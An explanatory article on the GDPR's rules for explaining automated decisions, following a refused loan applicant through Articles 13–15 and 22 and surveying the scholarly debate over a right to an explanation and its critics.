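# The legal duty to explain automated decisions: the GDPR in credit, work and education

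## Automated decisions and what the GDPR says about explaining them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's data protection law. It has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018 and binds most organisations that handle information about identifiable people in the EU. An organisation that uses software to make important decisions about people must tell them so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". This duty applies to banks, employers, universities and public offices.

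A refused loan application shows how the rules fit together. Suppose a man in Antwerp applies online for a €4,000 loan from a lender with its head office in Dublin. The lender turns him down within a minute of receiving his form, without any employee looking at it.

### From the form to the refusal

The lender's duties begin before the applicant presses anything. Under the GDPR, the lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 13, in the text published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), requires a controller that collects data from a person to tell them at that moment, among other things, who it is, what it wants the data for, how long it will keep the data and where they can complain. For automated decisions, Article 13(2)(f) also requires the lender to disclose that it makes them, give meaningful information about the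 logic involved, and set out the significance and likely consequences for the applicant. In practice, if the applicant finds this information at all, it will be in a privacy notice linked from the application page.

The lender then buys a credit score, a number predicting how likely a person is to pay, from a credit agency. The applicant did not supply that number, so Article 14 governs it instead of Article 13. Article 14(2)(g) repeats the wording of Article 13(2)(f), and Article 14 also obliges the lender to name the source of the data. The lender must provide this information within a reasonable period, one month at most. The agency is normally a controller too and owes the applicant a separate notice. Article 14 is weaker than Article 13 because it has exceptions that Article 13 lacks. For instance, a controller need not inform people where that would take disproportionate effort or where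 professional secrecy binds it.

Next the lender's software combines the form with the score and estimates the chance that he will default. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The definition in Article 4(4) covers performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability, behaviour and movements, among other things. The decision comes after the profiling, when the software compares the estimate with a cut-off and refuses the loan.

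That refusal is an automated decision: one based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The right has three exceptions, and they are wide. A controller may automate a decision

- if that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards; or
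- if the person has explicitly consented.

A lender will usually rely on the contract or on consent, and Article 22(3) then requires it to offer at least three safeguards. The applicant can have a human being step in, give his point of view, and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, these three minimums do not apply automatically, and the legislature must write suitable safeguards into the statute. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide for the public, covers all three exceptions at once and states only that safeguards "may include" human intervention. An applicant who read that sentence alone would underestimate what a lender must offer. Article 22(4) also bars controllers from basing automated decisions on especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, without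 explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts a spam filter, which acts with no human involvement, with a bank employee who consults a computer's credit assessment before deciding. The employee's decision is only partly automatic, although people in that position may simply follow the computer's assessment. Courts have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22.

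If a loan officer had refused the same application on a hunch, the lender would not have had to explain the logic. In the doctoral thesis *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, Bringas Colmenarejo (2025) asks why automated decisions attract these onerous obligations when equivalent human decisions do not. Part of an answer lies in the GDPR's preamble, which urges controllers that profile people to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. A faulty model can harm more people than a careless loan officer because it repeats its error for every applicant it scores.

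### Asking for the reasons

To find out why, the applicant can send the lender an access request under Article 15, which entitles him to a copy of his data and to information about their use. Article 15(1)(h) is the third provision to require "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. If the copy of his data shows a debt that belongs to somebody else, Article 16 obliges the lender to correct the record.

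The lender has one month to reply. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many to answer, but it must tell him about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. It can charge him only if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it decides not to act on the request, it must give its reasons within the first month and tell him that he can complain or go to court.

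Article 12(1) governs the form of both the answer and the notices under Articles 13 and 14. The information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and written in "clear and plain language". Even a complete answer does not meet that standard if only a statistician could follow it.

The applicant can use his safeguards under Article 22(3) alongside the access request. He can ask for an employee to review the case, point out that his salary rose last month, and contest the refusal. He will do this better if he already knows what counted against him, but the GDPR does not require the lender to delay its review until it has answered his access request.

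### Complaint, court action and fines

If the lender replies with two paragraphs about its commitment to responsible lending, the applicant can complain to a regulator, sue the lender, or do both.

Each member state must have at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that enforces the GDPR. Under Article 77, the loan applicant can complain to the authority where he lives, works or where the alleged infringement took place, so he can write to the Belgian one. Complaining is free, and a non-profit organisation can do it for him. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate", so it has some discretion over how much effort to spend on one refused loan. If it does not handle the complaint, or does not update him on it for three months, he can take the authority to court.

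His case crosses a border, and that makes it slower. When a company operates in several member states, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead. Here that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. (The Belgian authority could keep a case that substantially affected people only in Belgium, but the Irish one has three weeks to decide whether to take it over.) The procedure in Article 60 then runs as follows:

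1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority within a month, or two months in complex cases. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough.

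The Board's decision binds the authorities. If they uphold the complaint, the Irish authority addresses the final decision to the lender. If they reject it, the Belgian authority issues the rejection, so the applicant can challenge it in a Belgian court instead of an Irish one. Article 60 sets deadlines for the exchange of drafts but none for the investigation that comes first.

An authority that finds an infringement can reprimand the lender, order it to answer the access request, ban the processing, or impose a fine. For breaches of people's rights under Articles 12 to 22, which include every provision on explaining automated decisions, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a group with a turnover of €5 billion faces a maximum of €200 million. In setting the amount,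 the authority must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted deliberately, and how far it cooperated. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, so a state university or a benefits office may be exempt from fines.

A fine brings the applicant no money, but Article 82 lets anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from an infringement claim compensation from the controller, in this case the lender. The lender escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The applicant can bring this claim, or an action to enforce his rights, in the courts of the country where the lender has an establishment or where he lives. An applicant who wants the reasons for one decision can therefore sue in Belgium and avoid the cross-border procedure,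 though he bears the risk of legal costs.

If the Belgian judges are unsure what a provision of the GDPR means, they can ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. That court interprets the law and sends the case back, and its interpretation binds courts in every member state.

### Older rules that few people used

The idea is much older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of January 1978 forbade judges to use an automated profile of a person as a basis for a decision assessing that person's behaviour. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

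The EU took up both ideas in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. Article 12(a) gave them a right to obtain, on request, "knowledge of the logic involved". Courts and regulators rarely applied either provision.

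The GDPR repealed the Directive but kept its structure. The Directive took effect through national statutes, which could differ, whereas the GDPR applies directly in every member state. The GDPR added the right to have a human being step in, the right to contest the decision, and the duty to describe the logic before anyone asks. It also introduced fines based on worldwide turnover, whereas the Directive had left penalties to the member states. However, it loosened the rules in one respect by adding explicit consent to the list of exceptions.

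The 2016 wording of these provisions was still in force in early December 2026, but a proposal to amend the GDPR was under negotiation. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments had agreed their position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, three-way talks between the EU institutions were still to come.

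### What kind of explanation, and when

"Meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean two different things. A general explanation describes how a system works for everyone. The Dublin lender might write that its software considers income, existing debts and payment history, that missed payments count most, and that it refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default exceeds 8%. An individual explanation says why the system produced one person's result. The lender might write that the software put this applicant's risk at 11%, mainly because of two missed payments last spring. A general explanation would help someone deciding whether to apply, but the man in Antwerp needs an individual one, because only that would let him discover that the missed payments were not his.

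Before the software has run, there is no result to explain, so the notices under Articles 13 and 14 can only be general. Once a lender has refused a loan, it could give either a general or an individual explanation. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) pairs "global" explanations with the period before the decision and "local" ones with the period after it, using computer scientists' terms for general and individual. The pairing is sensible, but the GDPR's articles do not spell it out. They use identical words for the notice beforehand and the answer to a later request, so a lender could argue that it has met Article 15 by sending the applicant its privacy notice again.

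The word "explanation" appears in only one place in the GDPR, Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which the legislature gives its reasons; the GDPR has 173, followed by 99 articles. A recital is not binding on its own, so an authority cannot fine a lender for ignoring one. Courts do use recitals to interpret an article whose meaning is unclear, but not to contradict an article's plain meaning.

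Article 22(3) lists three safeguards for people who face automated decisions: human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision. Recital 71 lists the same three and adds "specific information" and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Such an explanation would address the individual decision after it was made, which is what the refused applicant is looking for, but the legislature left this right out of the binding text. Scholars argued for years over whether the omission meant that no such right existed, until the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on Recital 71 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) to find a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h).

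## Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation, or only to general information?

The dispute began in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. In a short paper for machine-learning researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford wrote that the new law would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. The press repeated the claim. In 2017 three other Oxford scholars, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed". Later that year Selbst and Powles defended the right in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, but not Goodman and Flaxman's reasoning for it.

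The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wachter and colleagues accepted that controllers owe people a general explanation, but denied that anyone could demand an individual one. They saw this as a weakness, warned that the law risked being "toothless", and proposed changes to it.

Selbst and Powles objected that a duty to describe how a system works is already a duty to explain. They also feared that the first company sued over these provisions would quote the title of the Wachter paper in its defence.

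### Contesting a decision without knowing the reasons

The main argument for the broad reading starts from Article 22(3), which lets people contest an automated decision. People cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing what it was based on. For example, the refused loan applicant in Antwerp cannot dispute missed payments he has never heard of.

Selbst and Powles argued that because Articles 13 to 15 give rights to individuals, the "meaningful" information they require must be meaningful to the individual, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed judging the information by what it enables that person to do. At a minimum, it should let people exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, would need to understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a case. Selbst and Powles accepted that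 explanations also matter for a person's sense of control over their life, but they thought this too vague a standard to outweigh a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets.

They did not want the law to prescribe a method of explanation. Requiring every controller to list the principal factors behind a decision might rule out complex models that could be usefully explained in another way.

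Other scholars reached similar conclusions. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued in 2017 for a right to "legibility", meaning information that is available and comprehensible to the person it concerns. Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, wrote for American readers that the GDPR includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions. She complained that the debate over that right had obscured the law's wider system for holding companies accountable for their algorithms.

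The limited reading relies on the text of Article 22(3), which lists the minimum safeguards and does not include an explanation. Wachter and colleagues saw no ambiguity there for a court to resolve. They also argued that it would be unfair to fine a company for breaching a duty that the legislature never clearly laid down. Contrary to the broad reading, a right to contest a decision can exist without a right to have it explained. Under the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998, a person could require the controller to take a new decision without being given any way to assess the old one.

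That is a possible meaning of "contest", but a poor one, because the applicant would only have the same file reviewed again, with the same stranger's debts in it. Wachter and colleagues recognised this difficulty and listed four ways in which a right to individual explanations might still emerge. One of the two they thought most plausible was that a court would find the right to contest meaningless without reasons. They suggested strengthening this argument by drawing on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

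### How the explanation ended up in a recital

Some of the best evidence for the limited reading came from the drafting history. The European Commission's proposal of 2012 contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013 a European Parliament report added one to the binding text, in what was then Article 20. That version would have given people the right to have a human assess their case and to receive an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. In its draft of December 2014, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the explanation out of the article and put it in a recital instead. The final law of 2016 does the same.

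Parliament had also wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text covers only those based "solely" on it.

Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislature had deliberately made the right to an explanation non-binding. Settled case law supported their view of recitals. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". This seriously weakened the argument in Goodman and Flaxman's original conference paper, which relied on Recital 71. According to Selbst and Powles, Goodman and Flaxman later dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14, without discussing the identical words in Article 15.

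Selbst and Powles replied that negotiators make and reject many proposals, so one rejection is weak evidence of what they intended. They also thought it conceivable that the drafters had left the explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information, though they offered no evidence for this. Even so, the decision not to list an explanation among the safeguards in Article 22 does not settle what "meaningful information" means in Article 15.

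The recital's reference to the decision reached "after such assessment" is also odd. In Parliament's draft, "such assessment" meant a human assessment. The recital kept the phrase, but its sentence mentions only human "intervention". Goodman and Flaxman, quoting the recital, replaced "such" with "algorithmic" in square brackets, while Selbst and Powles, quoting Parliament's draft, replaced it with "human". If the recital carries the draft's meaning, the explanation it describes covers only the outcome of a human review, and an applicant who never asked for a review would not receive one.

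### Notices that come before decisions

The argument from timing is simple for Article 13, because the notice comes before there is a decision to explain. Wachter and colleagues conceded that the argument is less clear-cut for Article 14, which gives the controller up to a month to send the notice. The Dublin lender refused the loan within a minute, so its notice about the credit score could easily arrive afterwards.

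Article 15 was harder for them. People can make an access request at any time, including after a decision, and they admitted that this made a right to individual reasons look plausible at first glance. They gave several grounds for rejecting it:

- Article 15(1)(h) repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, which suggests the same content.
- It speaks of "envisaged" consequences, which looks to the future. A credit agency can predict in general that a low score will raise interest rates, but it would be strange to make it predict the consequences of a decision already taken.
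- The German version refers to the effects that the controller intends, which again points to the system's purpose.
- Recital 71 speaks of "an explanation of the decision reached". If Article 15 meant the same thing, the drafters would have had little reason to use different words.

Selbst and Powles identified the weakness in the argument from identical wording. Articles 13 and 14 were read as requiring only general information because no decision had yet been made. A person can make a request under Article 15 after a decision, when the same phrase can require different information, so the shared wording does not by itself show that Article 15 is also limited to general information.

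Their other reply was less convincing. They argued that a controller can run a person's data through its model before it issues a decision, so even the notice under Article 13 could explain the individual result. The lender in Dublin could not have done that when the applicant filled in his form, because it had not yet bought his credit score.

Both sides also appealed to translations. Selbst and Powles pointed out that the French and Dutch texts require "useful" information where the English requires "meaningful" information, which supports their view that the information should be judged by what the person can do with it. All the language versions have equal legal force, so translations alone could not settle the dispute.

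### Whether a general account can leave out the individual case

Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction that the limited reading depends on. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. Anyone with a complete description of such a model and a person's data can therefore work out that person's result.

For example, suppose the lender starts every applicant at a 5% risk of default, adds three percentage points for each missed payment in the past year, and refuses anyone above 8%. If it publishes those rules, the man in Antwerp needs only the copy of his data that Article 15 entitles him to in order to work out an individual explanation. With two missed payments, his risk is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11%, which is above the lender's limit.

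Wachter and colleagues had already accepted this for simple models that a company discloses in full. Few companies disclose their models in full, and neither side thought the GDPR required them to. Nobody could calculate 11% from a notice that states only that missed payments count most.

Selbst and Powles answered that such a limited account would not be meaningful. They gave the example of a controller that reports how much each factor matters on average. A typical applicant would learn a good deal from this, but an unusual one would learn nothing, although both have the same right to meaningful information. The argument then depends on the original question of what "meaningful" requires, and no longer on how models work.

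They were also more cautious than their reputation suggests. They left open whether a controller must tailor its explanation to each person or may give general information, as long as the person can use it.

### Practice under the old Directive

Wachter and colleagues also examined how member states had applied the 1995 Directive's right to "knowledge of the logic involved". In France and the United Kingdom, controllers had to disclose the factors they took into account but not the exact weight of each. German law gave people a right to have the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision explained, and a separate right to learn the "logical structure" of the processing. They argued that the German legislature would not have needed the first right if knowledge of the logic had already included individual reasons.

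The inference from the German statute is good, but the case law gave the limited reading only weak support. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret. It did not decide how much of the "logic" an agency must disclose for an automated decision, because it found that a human had made the decision in question. In Austria most rulings required only an account of how the system worked, but in one case the data protection commission indicated that a person could also learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secret protection.

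Selbst and Powles dismissed the German and Austrian material as non-binding interpretations of provisions that few people had used, in a law the GDPR had since replaced. They stressed that the GDPR had added the word "meaningful", along with new safeguards. Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR's wording was narrower than the Directive's, which had referred to the logic in "any" automatic processing, so people might end up with less protection than before. Selbst and Powles called that reading "unfathomable". It is hard to reconcile with the legislature's decision to add rights and raise fines, although a law can strengthen people's position overall and still leave one right unchanged.

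### The regulators' guidelines of 2018

While scholars debated the question, the national data protection authorities had to tell companies how to comply. Their joint body at the time, the Article 29 Working Party, published draft guidelines in October 2017 and a final version, known as WP251, in February 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but companies follow them because the regulators who wrote them also impose fines.

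The working party read Article 15 narrowly, as calling for information about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". It said a controller should provide general information about the factors it considers and their weight "on an aggregate level". It also held that people making an access request are entitled to the same information they should already have received in the notice.

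Elsewhere in the same document, the regulators' working party sided with the broad reading. It wrote that the information must be comprehensive enough for people "to understand the reasons for the decision". A lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale, even if it bought the score from an agency. The working party also accepted the argument based on the right to contest a decision, writing that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis".

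These passages conflict, because an applicant can know the average weight of each factor without fully understanding how the lender decided to refuse him. Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, had found "only partial clarity" on this point in the draft. They thought the regulators were more interested in exploring new ideas than in resolving conflicts between the recitals and the articles. The final version did not resolve the conflict, so a company and a complainant could each cite it in their favour.

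### What survived the judgment of 2025

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the system works and the result it produced for the person. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports that the Court saw the provision's main purpose as enabling people to exercise their rights under Article 22(3).

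The Court accepted the argument from contestation and the idea that people must be able to act on the information. It went further than Selbst and Powles, who had not committed themselves to explanations of individual results. It found the right in Article 15, as Wachter and colleagues had anticipated in 2017. That was one of the two scenarios they considered most plausible, though they called it "plausible (but unlikely)".

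The arguments from timing and from "envisaged" consequences no longer hold for Article 15, and neither does the working party's statement that the article does not extend to particular decisions. The drafting history of Article 22 may still be accurate, but it no longer matters much because the Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15.

The Court used Recital 71 only to interpret Article 15, so it is still true that a recital cannot create a right on its own. Goodman and Flaxman's first argument is therefore still wrong, even though the right they announced does exist.

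The limited reading, that the GDPR requires only general information, also still holds for notices given before a decision, because the judgment concerned Article 15. People who want the reasons for a decision about them have to ask, and many will not know that they can.

Wachter and colleagues also made a second argument, which has held up better than their first. Even if a court recognised the right, they wrote, it would apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated and have serious effects, and trade secrets could restrict what people learn. A company might avoid the duty by giving an employee a nominal part in the decision. Selbst and Powles doubted that the law would allow this, but they left the question of scope to later interpretation.

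### The questions that reached the courts

Courts and regulators had addressed this question before the Court of Justice did. In March 2021, in a case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the Amsterdam district court read Article 15 in the light of Article 22 and required an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy 2022). The Court of Justice took a similar approach four years later.

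Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases of this kind from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They grouped the cases into disputes over the scope of the right, the content of an explanation, and the balance with competing interests. They found little disagreement in the cases about content, the issue that had divided scholars most sharply. According to Mike's summary of their study, the case law consistently required explanations that address the specific decision and allow the person to contest it.

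National courts disagreed about whether the duty to explain the logic applies only to automated decisions in the sense of Article 22. Wachter and colleagues and Selbst and Powles, on opposite sides of the academic dispute, had all assumed that it does. Some courts took the same view, while others applied Article 15(1)(h) more widely. The text gives the wider view some support, since it requires the information "at least in those cases", which implies that there may be others. The answer could decide whether a bank owes any explanation of the logic to someone refused a loan after an employee glanced at their credit score.

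Trade secrets were a side issue in 2017. Wachter and colleagues expected them to limit the right heavily, while Selbst and Powles denied that trade secrets should automatically take priority over it. The cases that Metikoš and Ausloos studied fall between these positions. Under them, a controller cannot refuse all explanation by invoking its business interests, but it may withhold some details, and what remains can be too little for a person to check the result for errors or bias.

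By 2026 a regulator could treat the existence of the right as settled. On 21 April the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the "right to explanation" in automated decision-making. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft sets requirements for the content, timing and presentation of explanations.

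## The view that explanations are the wrong remedy

While other scholars disputed whether the right to an explanation existed, Lilian Edwards, a data protection lawyer, and Michael Veale, a specialist in machine learning, asked whether it was worth having. Their 2017 paper, *Slave to the Algorithm*, warned that the search for an enforceable right to an explanation might be "at best distracting". Some of their doubts were about the wording of the GDPR, and the Court of Justice has since answered several of those. Their main objection, which does not depend on how a court reads Article 15, was that many people harmed by automated decisions would be no better off even if every controller answered every access request fully and on time.

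Later critics have added objections of their own, and they disagree about what should take the place of explanations.

### Work that falls on the person

Edwards and Veale compared explanations with online consent. Visitors to a website tick a box to accept its privacy policy without reading it, and they could not negotiate the terms if they did. Their consent makes the data collection look legitimate but gives them no real control. Edwards and Veale feared that explanations would create a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They thought explanations could be worse than consent, since an explanation might be too poor to help even an expert.

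The refused applicant in Antwerp would have to realise that software made the decision, write to the lender and perhaps the credit agency, wait for a reply, understand it and then argue his case. For a €4,000 loan, he might sensibly try another lender instead.

Going to court is harder still. Edwards and Veale pointed out that many EU countries had no general system of class actions and were cutting legal aid. The GDPR lets non-profit bodies act for people, but they cannot claim compensation without a person's mandate. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 has since narrowed this gap by letting approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups, including over GDPR breaches.

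Edwards and Veale also observed that people often want something other than an explanation. In the case that established the "right to be forgotten", Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop showing an old newspaper notice about a debt he had repaid long ago, and he had no apparent interest in why the search engine ranked it so high. But they conceded that an explanation may well help someone overturn an automated refusal of credit or welfare. Many of their examples came from advertising and search, so this part of their critique has less force for loans, jobs and university places.

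Critics of explanations as a remedy preferred duties that apply before a system goes into use. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, before it starts high-risk processing. If the controller cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Article 42 encourages voluntary certification. A certifier could examine the software's design, test its results, or approve an organisation's whole procedure for using it.

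Edwards and Veale acknowledged that these alternatives had weaknesses, since privacy seals had a bad record and impact assessments could turn into form-filling that changed nothing. They also suggested an ombudsman, or a "supercomplaint" that would let an organisation challenge a system as a whole.

### Discrimination that no single letter shows

Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but software often does harm through how it sorts groups. Suppose the Dublin lender's model counts a short time at the current address against an applicant. The lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants from the ethnic majority and 250 of 1,000 from a minority whose members move house more often. It sends all 350 people a true individual explanation, and many of the letters mention time at the address, but none reveals that the lender refuses 10% of one group and 25% of the other. An applicant would need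 the other 1,999 results to discover that, and Article 15 entitles him only to his own.

Edwards and Veale used an example from the United States, a 2013 study by the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney of the advertisements that Google's AdSense service showed beside searches for 2,184 racially associated names. On one of the two websites she examined, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney found this by comparing the advertisements, without knowing how the system worked. A person who saw one such advertisement could not have detected the pattern, and might have struggled to show that the advertisement was a "decision" with significant effects.

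The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions that rely on especially sensitive data such as race. Edwards and Veale also pointed out that to invoke these rules, a person must know which data the system used, and may need an explanation to find out. Deleting one's data does not help much either, because a model trained on thousands of people barely changes when one of them withdraws.

This objection is sound for hidden patterns but weaker when a model explicitly uses a protected characteristic, because an applicant who learns that his age counted heavily against him has an argument to take to court.

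One substitute for explanations is an audit, in which someone with access to the results compares them across groups. An auditor of a lender would also have to check whether the groups repay their loans at different rates, because the lender may argue that it refuses one group more often because of higher risk. Edwards and Veale wanted regulators and non-governmental organisations to review whole systems in this way. Yet they described data protection authorities as badly underfunded and short of technical staff, so an audit regime would need money as well as legal powers. Viljoen (2021), in the *Yale Law Journal*, goes further and argues for moving from individual rights over data towards democratic institutions that govern its use.

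### Explanations that nobody can check

An applicant who receives a clear explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment made this problem worse. As Metikoš reads it, the Court excluded from the explanation any information too technical for a lay person, including the mathematical formula behind a score. The controller therefore produces and selects the explanation by itself, and a company that has done something wrong has an incentive to choose an account that calms the person down.

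Even honest companies face a difficulty, because analysts can sometimes derive several contradictory explanations from the same complex model. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. The judgment also lets a controller that is concerned about revealing trade secrets send the information to an authority or a court, which then decides what the person may see. Metikoš expects companies to use this step to delay explanations, because the authorities are already overloaded.

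The word "sedative" refers to research on procedural justice, which has found that people can value being informed and heard even when it does not affect the outcome. Some would count the resulting trust as a benefit, but Metikoš considers it a danger because a considerate letter might persuade people to accept a decision they had good grounds to challenge.

Metikoš goes slightly too far in summing up the law as a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". Article 15 requires information about the logic involved, and a false explanation doesn't provide it. Article 58 also lets an authority demand whatever information it needs from a controller. In practice, however, the applicant cannot tell when an explanation is false, and the authority may never look into a case that nobody complains about.

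In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identified four functions of giving reasons in law: it leads to better and fairer decisions, supports due process, respects the autonomy of the people involved, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. The first works through pressure on a human being, since a judge who has to write down reasons will decide more carefully, but software does not respond to that pressure. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concluded that explanations of AI systems serve only the last function well, and that a right to them could sometimes do people more harm than good.

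The argument takes too little account of how a duty to explain affects the people who build and buy the software. A lender's staff may drop a questionable variable if they know they will have to defend it to customers. The conclusion about due process is also too broad, because an explanation can reveal a factual error, such as a stranger's debt in the applicant's file.

Metikoš does not want to abolish the right. Like the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Metikoš wants organisations making high-stakes decisions to use models simple enough to read directly. The invented scoring rule of 5% plus three points for each missed payment is such a model, so nobody needs to approximate how it reaches a score. But simplicity is not enough, because an applicant who is not allowed to see the rule still has to take the lender's word for it. Metikoš therefore also calls for as much access as possible for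 critical outsiders, and hopes that the separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act will come to include both demands.

### Reasons instead of calculations

Even a true and verifiable account of a calculation may leave out what the person most needs to know. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrived at a conclusion (the "context of discovery") and the reasons that support it (the "context of justification"). The parties to a court case expect the judgment to give facts, legal rules and an argument connecting them, not a description of the neurons that fired while the judge was thinking. In Górski's view, technical explanations of credit scores are closer to a description of the neurons than to a justification.

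The Dublin lender could explain its refusal by showing how two missed payments took the applicant over its limit. To justify the refusal, it would also have to say why missed payments in the past year are fair evidence of his ability to repay, why it set the limit at 8%, and which legal and contractual provisions allow it to decide this way. The applicant could then dispute the rule as well as the data. If the lender bought the score from an agency, citing the agency would not be enough, just as a court cannot justify a judgment merely by noting that an expert gave an opinion.

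Despite the paper's title, Górski wants to extend the right to an explanation and argues that existing law already supports this. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, controllers should explain why they consider certain categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification. In his view, companies that disclose only technical details are taking part in a "regulatory fiction" of compliance. In *Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms*, Hildebrandt had similarly called for a right not to be subject to automated decisions "without a contestable justification".

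Górski wants the applicant to receive the justification. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, would direct it mainly to regulators. They define accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A single refused applicant has limited information and little power over a bank, but a regulator can demand that the bank defend its commercial aims, its choice of data and the design of the whole procedure. The bank made many of these decisions before the applicant applied.

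A duty to justify decisions also has a weakness, because an organisation can give respectable reasons for a decision it reached on other grounds. A lender whose model penalises a minority through their addresses could send a persuasive letter about prudent lending. Górski suggests that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could draft the justifications. He acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts and proposes supporting them with logical rules written by experts. Without some check that the stated reasons match how the lender's model behaves, such justifications would be the sedative that Metikoš describes, so a justification still depends on an accurate explanation.

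### Kaminski's case for having both

Kaminski reviewed *Slave to the Algorithm* in 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work. She praised its survey of the GDPR's other tools but objected to its "almost offhand dismissal" of transparency for individuals. She was also surprised that Edwards and Veale had not discussed the right to have incorrect data corrected.

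Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, developed the reply into a theory. She separated three reasons for regulating automated decisions. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, which audits and other system-wide checks often address best. Dignitary concerns are about treating a person as an individual instead of an object to be sorted. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. She argued that only individual rights can fully address the last two. For example, a person can recognise that a speeding driver was on the way to hospital, a fact that a machine might not treat as relevant. An audit could find the system accurate on average without correcting the decision about that driver.

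Her other argument is against the alternatives. *Binary Governance* describes impact assessments under the GDPR as mostly internal to the company, involving at most the regulator and leaving out civil society and independent experts. Without outside scrutiny, companies may come to dominate the process. Individual explanations are then one of the few ways for the public to learn how a system behaves, and journalists and campaigners can combine many of them into evidence about a group. Kaminski admitted that this would be slow and expensive. In the lending example, campaigners would also need explanations from successful applicants, who have little reason to request them.

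*Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights*, published in Internet Policy Review, found the power that the GDPR gives individuals "severely limited", but proposed using access requests collectively instead of giving up on them. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, presented impact assessments as a link between the two approaches, since a company's assessment of its system can also supply explanations for the people the system affects.

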